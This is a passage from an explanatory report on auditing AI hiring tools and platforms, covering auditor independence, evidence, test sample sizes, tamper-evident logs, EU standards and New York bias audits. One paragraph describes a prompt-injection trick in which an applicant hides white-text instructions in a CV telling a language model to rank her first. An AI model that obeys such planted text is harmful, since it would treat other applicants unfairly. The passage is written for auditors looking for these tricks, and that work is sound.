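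Rotation also has drawbacks, since a new auditor needs time to learn how the tool works and may miss what someone familiar with it would have noticed. EU law normally makes banks and listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, which is a long time for AI software. Replacing the lead auditor every three years or so, and the firm less often, seems a reasonable compromise for a small vendor.

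### Would another arrangement work better?

Because the problem comes from clients paying their own auditors, several proposals would stop clients from choosing or paying them. The Gujarat experiment supports random assignment, but this works only if the auditors in the pool are roughly interchangeable. Testing a plant's chimney takes an engineer with the right equipment, while auditing a hiring tool takes someone who understands statistics, employment law and the particular kind of model. A random draw could assign a specialist in medical imaging to the hiring tool. The EU has taken the opposite approach, and Annex VII lets the provider apply to any notified body it likes.

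Pooled fees would leave the choice of auditor open, but auditors would no longer risk losing a client by writing a harsh report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would combine funding and accreditation in one body. Both plans suit a handful of rich developers better than thousands of small vendors, but a levy could reach the small vendors. If vendors paid €1,000 a year for each of 5,000 high-risk systems, the fund would have €5 million a year, enough to audit 100 systems, or one in fifty, at €50,000 each. Someone other than the vendor would choose which systems to audit. The fund would also need protection from companies that could stop contributing, because they would have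 the same influence over it that they now have over individual auditors.

An official overseer would inspect the auditors without changing the market for audits. After the Enron scandal, the United States created one for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate the problem across the profession. Still, they suggest that audits often go wrong even in a field with a century of practice and agreed rules. By comparison, a California Senate committee analysis estimated that an earlier version of the AI auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, which would cover a list and a complaints channel but not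 regular inspections.

Insurers could also replace auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This gives the insurer a better incentive than any auditor has to judge risks accurately, but only for harms that lead to successful claims. Rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue, so an insurer could treat the hiring tool as nearly harmless when setting the premium.

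All of these remedies need people with the right skills, who are scarce. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly analysis. They had a reason to say so, but supporters of auditing largely agree. The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, describes AI assurance as dramatically under-resourced, although it adds that independent assessors are already evaluating real systems. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that overly strict credentials could restrict the supply of evaluators and narrow who takes part.

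The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) sets out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective, and cautions against rushing to build a poor system. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". This is a good reason not to give audited companies legal protection early on, but a weaker reason not to check the auditors who are already working.

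A regulator with a small budget could start by repeating a random sample of existing audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. For New York's bias audits, this would mean obtaining the original records and recalculating the impact ratios, which might take a few days per audit. Auditors would know that someone might check their figures, and vendors could still choose their auditor. Repeat checks may not be enough on their own, because the plants in the Gujarat experiment also had randomly assigned auditors whom they didn't pay.

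## Gathering evidence that supports a conclusion

Recalculating a bias audit from the original records would catch a wrong or invented figure, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor handed over all its records or whether last year's applicants resemble this year's. Auditors have to settle such questions before they sign off, and AI auditors can borrow most of the rules for doing so from accountants.

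### Enough evidence, of the right kind

Accountants who check something other than financial statements, such as a company's emissions figures or its claims about an AI system, usually work under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. It requires evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it bears on the claim and the accountant has reason to trust it.

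A large quantity of evidence can't make up for poor quality. If a vendor claims that its hiring tool treats men and women the same, even 10,000 trustworthy records of how fast the tool processes applications are irrelevant. A sales manager's word that the tool is fair is relevant but not trustworthy, and hearing it from five sales managers adds little. Under ISAE 3000, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it exists in writing.

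The amount of work depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance on the vendor's claim, the auditor would draw her own sample of applications, trace them back to the clients' records and test the procedures that produce the figures. For limited assurance, she would mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit, such as a jump in the number of shortlisted women in the month before the audit. If she finds one, she has to investigate further.

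ISAE 3000 lets the depth of a limited review vary between jobs, so two reports with the same wording may be based on very different amounts of work. The summary of what the auditor did is therefore the most useful part of such a report.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, for a claim about how the hiring tool behaves.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
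|---|---|---|
| Company statements | What the vendor is willing to claim in public | Whether the claim is true |
| Documents | What the vendor planned, decided and recorded | Whether staff followed the plan; anything nobody wrote down |
| Interviews | How people really work, and where the documents are wrong | How often something happens; what staff are afraid to mention |
| Logs | What the tool did with particular applications | Why it did so; events outside the log; later alterations |
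| Tests through the public interface | How the product responds to chosen inputs | Causes; rare failures; whether every customer gets the same version |
| Tests with access to internals | Causes, hidden weaknesses, and which version is running | How recruiters use the rankings |
| Tests the auditor designs | Whether the claim survives conditions the vendor didn't choose | Anything outside the design |

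The order depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether recruiters ever open applications ranked below tenth would learn more from interviews and a record of the recruiters' clicks than from full access to the model. The last row also concerns who designs a test rather than how much access it needs. These are separate matters, because an auditor can design her own tests for the public interface, while a vendor can give her access to its model and still dictate what she does with it.

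Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With "white-box" access, she can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it to see what it can do. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the company's own test results.

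They mainly argue that outputs alone show only how a system behaved on the inputs someone thought to try. An auditor who can't see inside the system has to search for failures by trial and error, can't examine its parts separately, and can seldom tell the company what to fix. With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and use that to find weak points directly.

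The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is strong for rare or hidden failures and weaker for simple statistics. An auditor can count how many women a model shortlisted without seeing its parameters. Auditors also need skill to use this access, because researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a large model. The usual objection is that outsiders might leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, as financial auditors often do.

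Two years later, most outside assessors still worked with public products and information, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They point out that such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose matching auditors' access to the level of assurance an audit promises.

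An auditor with complete access to a model can still miss faults elsewhere in the product. The hiring tool's model might rank every text it receives perfectly while the software that extracts text from a PDF drops half of each two-column CV. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Some of that research still confused the model with the whole system. One study set out to audit systems that detect skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models. Aviation auditors follow a stricter rule that requires testing the assembled aircraft for faults that arise between components.

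### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the vendor claims that its tool loses part of an applicant's work history in fewer than one application in 1,000. The auditor runs some applications through the tool, compares the output with the originals and finds no failures. How many applications must she test for this result to support the vendor's claim?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, 300 support a claim of below 1%, and the vendor's claim requires about 3,000.

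The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would produce a clean run of 3,000 at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

Failures raise the number quickly:

| Failures found | Tests needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The auditor has to set the number of tests in advance. If she keeps adding tests after failures and stops once the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

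Requiring a test with no failures can also often reject tools that are as good as their vendors claim. A tool that fails once in 2,000 applications is well within the claimed failure rate, but it would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. A tool that fails once in 10,000 would do so about 74% of the time. To pass reliably, a vendor needs either a much better tool than it advertises or a larger test that allows a few failures.

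Testing alone is impractical when failures are very rare. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, an auditor would need three million tests without a failure, so the auditor has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the system's design and user reports.

### Why 3,000 clean tests can still mislead

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor short of time might write 100 CVs and make 30 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the tool can read one version, it can probably read the other 29. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 30 in a group and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. The upper bound rises from the 0.1% the vendor claimed to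 about 1.5%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose the auditor tests only tidy PDFs, but 5% of real applicants send a photograph of a printed CV, and the tool loses part of the CV in 4% of those cases. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the limit, and testing more tidy PDFs would not reveal it. To make the same claim about photographs alone, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 of them.

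Volkswagen exploited the gap between laboratory tests and road driving. Software in its diesel cars detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven.

Random samples are also a poor guide to deliberate manipulation. An applicant can use white text to hide an instruction in her CV telling a language model to rank her first. Such an instruction may never appear among 3,000 ordinary applications, but once one applicant finds wording that works, others can copy it. The auditor has to look for such tricks herself, and whether she finds them depends more on her skill than on the number of attempts.

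Finally, the result applies only to the version she tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the hiring tool, a report could state that the figure holds for version 3.2 on PDFs in Italian and English, until the vendor changes the model or the text extraction. The vendor could then repeat the test on new applications overnight, since running 3,000 files takes little work once someone has prepared them.

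### Records that nobody can quietly change

A log is good evidence only if the company can't rewrite it before the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits on whether the company could rewrite the logs and on two kinds of independence. Their scheme is for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, and for audits in which one AI system checks another.

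| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system | The same model family, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The company that runs or supplies it |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a shared cloud service | A supplier that fakes records before sealing them |
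| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | Nothing | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A typical New York bias audit would get 2 for control, because the client pays an outside firm, but if its records come from ordinary company logs, it would get 1 for records and therefore 1 overall. The city's definition of an independent auditor covers only control, and the EU AI Act requires logs but not protection against tampering.

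Reaching grade 2 for records is fairly easy. Each night, the hiring vendor's software could compute a fingerprint of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The vendor could then sign the fingerprint and deposit it with an outside organisation. If the vendor edited the log six months later, its new fingerprint wouldn't match the deposited one. Grade 3 requires hardware that proves which software produced the record, which is still hard to do for the largest models.

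A record protected against tampering can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that took fingerprints of thousands of public web pages. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at its limit of about 8 million bytes, so the fingerprint was correct but covered only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore say that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the auditor left out.

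The column on shared AI matters because two models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. If the vendor's and the auditor's AI checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults escape both. With a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, that share becomes 0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9. The paper cites an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, about 5% of faults escape both checkers. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply to audits.

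The paper also models how well different audit arrangements would detect faults. An internal team that uses an AI checker from the same family and reads ordinary logs would detect only 5.9% of two kinds of fault and none of two others. An outside firm with the same AI checker and tamper-evident logs would detect 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an internal team with unrelated AI and better-protected records would detect 51.6%. These figures depend on assumed values, and the 5.9% could range from 2% to about 16% under other reasonable assumptions. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that an external audit is always more independent, but nobody has tested it on real audits.

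Taking the lowest grade also has a drawback. By the paper's own calculations, some audits that fail its minimum for high-risk systems would find more faults than an audit that just meets it. Readers need all three grades to see this.

Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for software that only scores applications for a human decision-maker. Their scheme would therefore not cover the hiring tool, though its vendor has the same opportunity to edit its logs. The whole scheme would apply if the vendor added an agent that contacts applicants and rejects some of them on its own.

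### The EU's first harmonised standard for AI

An auditor who follows a recognised standard doesn't have to invent her criteria, and readers can compare her report with others. The EU now has one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, and more are coming. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for these standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, a new request moved the deadline to August 2026.

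CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. The European Commission then had to check that it reflects the AI Act before citing it in the Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy-tracking service.

The hiring vendor can now follow EN 18286 to gain a presumption that it meets Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by claiming that it "changes everything". The standard covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation and control over the product's life. It doesn't give the vendor a presumption that its tool is accurate or that its training data are suitable. A provider of remote face recognition also can't avoid assessment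 by a notified body by following this standard alone.

The other standards in the suite cover topics such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment and a vote by national members in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry from that stage, gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard is published on schedule and cited as quickly, vendors would have the cited standard about eight months before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

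To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a delayed AI standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If a standard skipped the vote, comments from the consultation would wait for the next version, so vendors might have to follow a standard with faults that commenters had already pointed out. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* entry shows one closing in June 2026.

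Outsiders have found it hard to follow this work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). These standards will determine in practice what counts as adequate testing. Legislators debated the AI Act in public, but private bodies write the standards and normally charge for copies.

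### The NIST framework and what researchers cite

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it might affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds.

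The section on measuring is the most relevant to auditors. Under it, organisations should document their test data, metrics and tools, test the system in conditions similar to those of its intended use, and record how far the results generalise. People who didn't build the system should also help assess it. An auditor could judge the hiring vendor's tests against these points, which would have exposed the missing photographs.

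But the framework has no pass marks, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A vendor that calls itself "aligned with NIST" may have done all of this or very little. The employer in Milan should ask which of the framework's outcomes the vendor worked on and what evidence it has for each.

Researchers who design AI audits seldom use standards. Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how an AI system's parts, surroundings or neighbouring systems fit together. Fewer than 5% of the 58 (two at most) cited an established standard or certification. Together, the documents set out more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities, from robustness to trust. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than half used the word "auditor".

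This evidence covers research papers, not the firms that sell audits. The review covered only one type of audit, drew mainly on academic databases, and left out the standards published by ISO and the engineers' association IEEE. Its search ended long before EN 18286 appeared. Even so, two auditors using methods from this literature could examine the same hiring tool and reach opposite conclusions while both following a published approach.

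### Audit rules for large online platforms

The most detailed legal rules on auditing algorithms come from a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as explaining how a recommendation system works, assessing risks to society and reducing them. The hiring vendor is far too small for this requirement to apply, but LinkedIn, which recommends jobs to its users, must be audited.

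The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work:

1. The platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of the relevant algorithms.
2. The auditor estimates the audit risk for each duty before starting any other procedure.
3. She writes down her criteria, the size of error she will tolerate and the tests she plans. The report must disclose any later changes to the method.
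4. She tests the platform's controls and analyses information about its compliance with each duty. She also tests the algorithms themselves where she has reasonable doubts or considers it necessary.
5. She reaches a conclusion on each duty and then an overall opinion.

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. The regulation requires her to consider three sources of this risk. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and of the duty being audited, and it is higher for a video platform popular with children than for a hotel-booking site. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to catch an error or omission in what it reports. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also fails to catch that error or omission.

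Accountants traditionally multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the overall audit risk, although the regulation doesn't require this. Suppose the auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. If she wants an overall risk of 5%, she can accept a detection risk of 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If she finds that the platform's controls don't work at all, control risk becomes 100% and she has to cut detection risk to 10% by testing more. The percentages are judgments, so the result is less precise than it looks. The method's main benefit is that it requires more testing when controls are weak.

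The second important idea is the materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors, singly or added together, would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusion. In its bias test, the hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.75 and needed at least 0.8 to pass. The vendor counted 240 shortlisted women. If it had missed five more, the tool would still fail, but if it had missed 16, the true ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the tool would pass. An auditor of that test would therefore need to set the threshold below 16 such errors.

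Auditors cannot calculate a threshold like this for many of the platforms' duties. The regulation lets them express materiality in words, and a phrase such as "significant shortcomings in the risk assessment" leaves them a lot of discretion.

The sampling rules address several problems that can make 3,000 clean tests unreliable as evidence. The platform may not interfere with the choice of sample. The sample must represent the whole audit period and account for changes to the service and, where relevant, for differences in how a personalised algorithm treats people. The auditor must justify the sample's size in the report.

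The rules on testing are looser. An auditor with no doubts about a recommendation system may be able to approve it after studying documents and logs, without running an experiment. Under the regulation's introductory recitals, audits of algorithms should include tests, for instance in a simulated environment or by trying to trick the system, but recitals only guide interpretation of the binding articles.

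The conclusion on each duty takes one of three forms:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements |
| Negative | It did not comply |

An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative, so a platform that meets 59 of 60 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets none. Readers can learn more from the individual conclusions.

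An opinion of "positive with comments" may mean that the platform met an easy target it set for itself, because the auditor bases her criteria on information about the platform's own benchmarks. She can find that the platform complied and add a remark that the target is low. The regulation is stricter about the most important duties. For measures that reduce risks to society, the auditor must judge whether they are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and compare how the platform dealt with the risks before and after it introduced them.

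### What the first platform audits concluded

Platforms must publish the audit report within three months after the audit is completed, according to the EUR-Lex summary of the rules. The first group did so in late November 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the auditing. Many of the overall opinions were negative, even where auditors found that the platform complied with most of its individual duties.

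In some reports, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since the regulator might soon contradict them, but it left gaps where readers would most want an independent view. An auditor with full access to a platform's data might have found something the investigators missed.

The negative opinions may seem surprising after the Gujarat experiment, since the platforms also choose and pay their own auditors. One reason may be that the Commission supervises the platforms closely and receives every report, so an auditor who overlooked an obvious failure would risk embarrassment. Another may be that a negative opinion harms the platform less than the word suggests. One missed duty is enough for a negative opinion, so an auditor can give one over a late or incomplete disclosure and still accept the platform's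 own account of how it handles the most serious risks.

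## Auditing for bias, and whether published audits reduce it

Auditors have less discretion in New York's bias audit than in a platform audit, because the city prescribes the calculations. Employers have had to publish the results since July 2023, so researchers can study what the audits look like in practice and whether they have changed anything.

### What the auditor has to calculate

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgment in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this requirement narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. If recruiters give the tool's score the same weight as a written test, the law doesn't apply. The employer decides for itself whether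 its use of a tool meets the definition.

If the tool picks candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their fourteen combinations, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool theirs. An employer can rely on pooled data only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, but the city has set no standard for either significance or test data. The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give that group's size and rate. The summary must also give the number of people whose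 sex or race the employer didn't know.

The department's question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rule includes a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that audit, ten of the fourteen combined groups have ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

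### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold, or four-fifths rule, comes from US agencies' Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below it generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

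The rule is crude. If a tool rejects 1% of men and 5% of women, it rejects women five times as often, yet the ratio of the selection rates is 0.96, which looks excellent. The rule also ignores sample size. In another of the city's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Comparing every group with the one selected most often makes chance differences look even larger. Suppose an unbiased tool selects 40% of every group in the long run, and an audit covers 50 people in each of the fourteen combined groups. By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be near 52% and the lowest near 28%, a ratio of about 0.55. With 500 people in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.83. One low ratio among fourteen small groups is therefore weak evidence of bias, and an auditor should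 say so in the report.

The rule may soon lose its federal basis. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not directly change New York's audits, because the city defines the impact ratio in its own rule.

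Another EEOC decision could affect them more. On 8 December 2026, the agency voted to scrap the demographic report that tens of thousands of companies have had to file on their staff since the 1960s, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). New York's rule takes its sex and race categories from that report, so the city may have to redefine them. The July proposal also covered related record-keeping duties, according to *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026). If employers keep fewer demographic records, future bias audits will be missing more data.

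### Working the hiring tool's numbers

Suppose the New York employer sets the hiring tool to send its recruiters the applicants who score above a cut-off. Over a year, the tool sends them 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Many readers would take that as a passing result.

The ratio of 0.84 has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.96. The usual way to calculate this is to take the logarithm of the ratio, go 1.96 standard errors either side, and convert back. The standard error of the logarithm here is √(1/210 − 1/500 + 1/250 − 1/500), or about 0.069. The interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence that the tool selects women less often. But it includes 0.8, so the audit can't show whether the tool would meet the four-fifths rule over a longer period. The city doesn't require auditors to publish an interval,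 and a job applicant would see only the 0.84.

Now add 400 applicants who left the question about sex blank, of whom the tool selected 160. The required calculation leaves them out, but they could change the answer completely:

| What the 400 might be | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the required audit | 250 of 500 (50%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.84 |
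| 200 men (110 selected) and 200 women (50 selected) | 360 of 700 (51%) | 260 of 700 (37%) | 0.72 |
| 200 men (50 selected) and 200 women (110 selected) | 300 of 700 (43%) | 320 of 700 (46%) | 1.07 |
| 160 men, all selected, and 240 women, all rejected | 410 of 660 (62%) | 210 of 740 (28%) | 0.46 |

The 0.72 is plausible, though the last row is not. It requires the tool to select 25% of the women who left the question blank, compared with 42% of those who answered it. The employer can't rule this out from its own records.

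An outside reader has less information, because the summary has to include the 400 but not the 160. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report outcomes for people whose sex or race is unknown, and calculate bounds like these. The employer already has the figures, so this would take it almost no extra work.

### Why the median score can hide bias

If the tool only scores applicants and leaves the selection to recruiters, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead. This is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The trouble is that few employers interview half of the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiters interview the top 100:

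| | 500 men | 500 women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| In the top 100 | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The required audit would report a perfect 1.00 even though men got 70 of the 100 interviews. This could happen if the tool gives extra points for long, unbroken experience in senior jobs, which would change the ranking among the strongest applicants but have little effect on who scores in the top half. The opposite error is also possible, where the audit reports a gap at the median that disappears among the top scores.

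Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. For the hiring tool, ratios for the top 5%, 10% and 25% would probably be enough, as long as one of these is close to the cut-off the recruiters use. Matching the cut-off is harder with pooled data because each employer sets its own.

### How many employers publish an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, as a determined job-seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

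The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 believed that the law didn't apply to them. The 5% figure may not hold for shops or warehouses, because the sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates.

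The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a reason to publish only good results, since a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. They also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though they couldn't establish why.

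Auditors have described the same thing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law between July and December 2023. In a companion study, Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

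The interviews also show how an auditor could produce a good result without inventing anything. Employers have to comply, but vendors hold much of the data, and some were reluctant to share it. The city gives little guidance on choosing records, and one auditor admitted that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said the firm wouldn't do this. Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is.

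Sixteen interviews can't show how common these practices are, and most of the 42 people the researchers invited didn't take part. Many who took part sell audits or advice and had little to gain from criticising their own product, so their complaints are more believable than their praise.

### What the published audits contain

The most thorough study of the audits themselves is by Gerchick and colleagues, who spent hundreds of hours searching from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and job. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all of that software falls under the law.

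| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Data used (44 reports) | Real data in 75%, test data in 16%, unclear in 9% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use that the researchers could find, although the law requires one | 86% of audits |

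The 53% is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and these were spread randomly across audits, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one of them.

It is harder to say how much of the 53% reflects real bias. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, rather than by sex alone. Groups in these comparisons are smaller, so chance affects the ratios more. But in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. Chance alone might produce some of these results, but an employer that gets one ought to investigate.

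The test data were sometimes meaningless, so a job applicant could learn nothing about the tool from the audit. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair if the sample were large enough. Another produced the same selection rate for every group.

Audits that used real data had different problems. Several employers posted audits with identical figures, apparently because they used the same vendor's tool and the auditor had pooled their records. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Many reports also omitted ratios for Indigenous groups under the 2% rule, so the groups with the fewest applicants got the least information. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios lacked information because of this rule.

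To see how much the missing answers mattered, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the impact ratios on the assumption that everyone with unknown sex or race belonged to a single group. Under that assumption, which they concede is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. These percentages show how many of the published ratios can't support the claim that a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

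Auditors and vendors made such claims anyway. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers never saw this auditor fail a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Finding bias, reducing it and preventing harm

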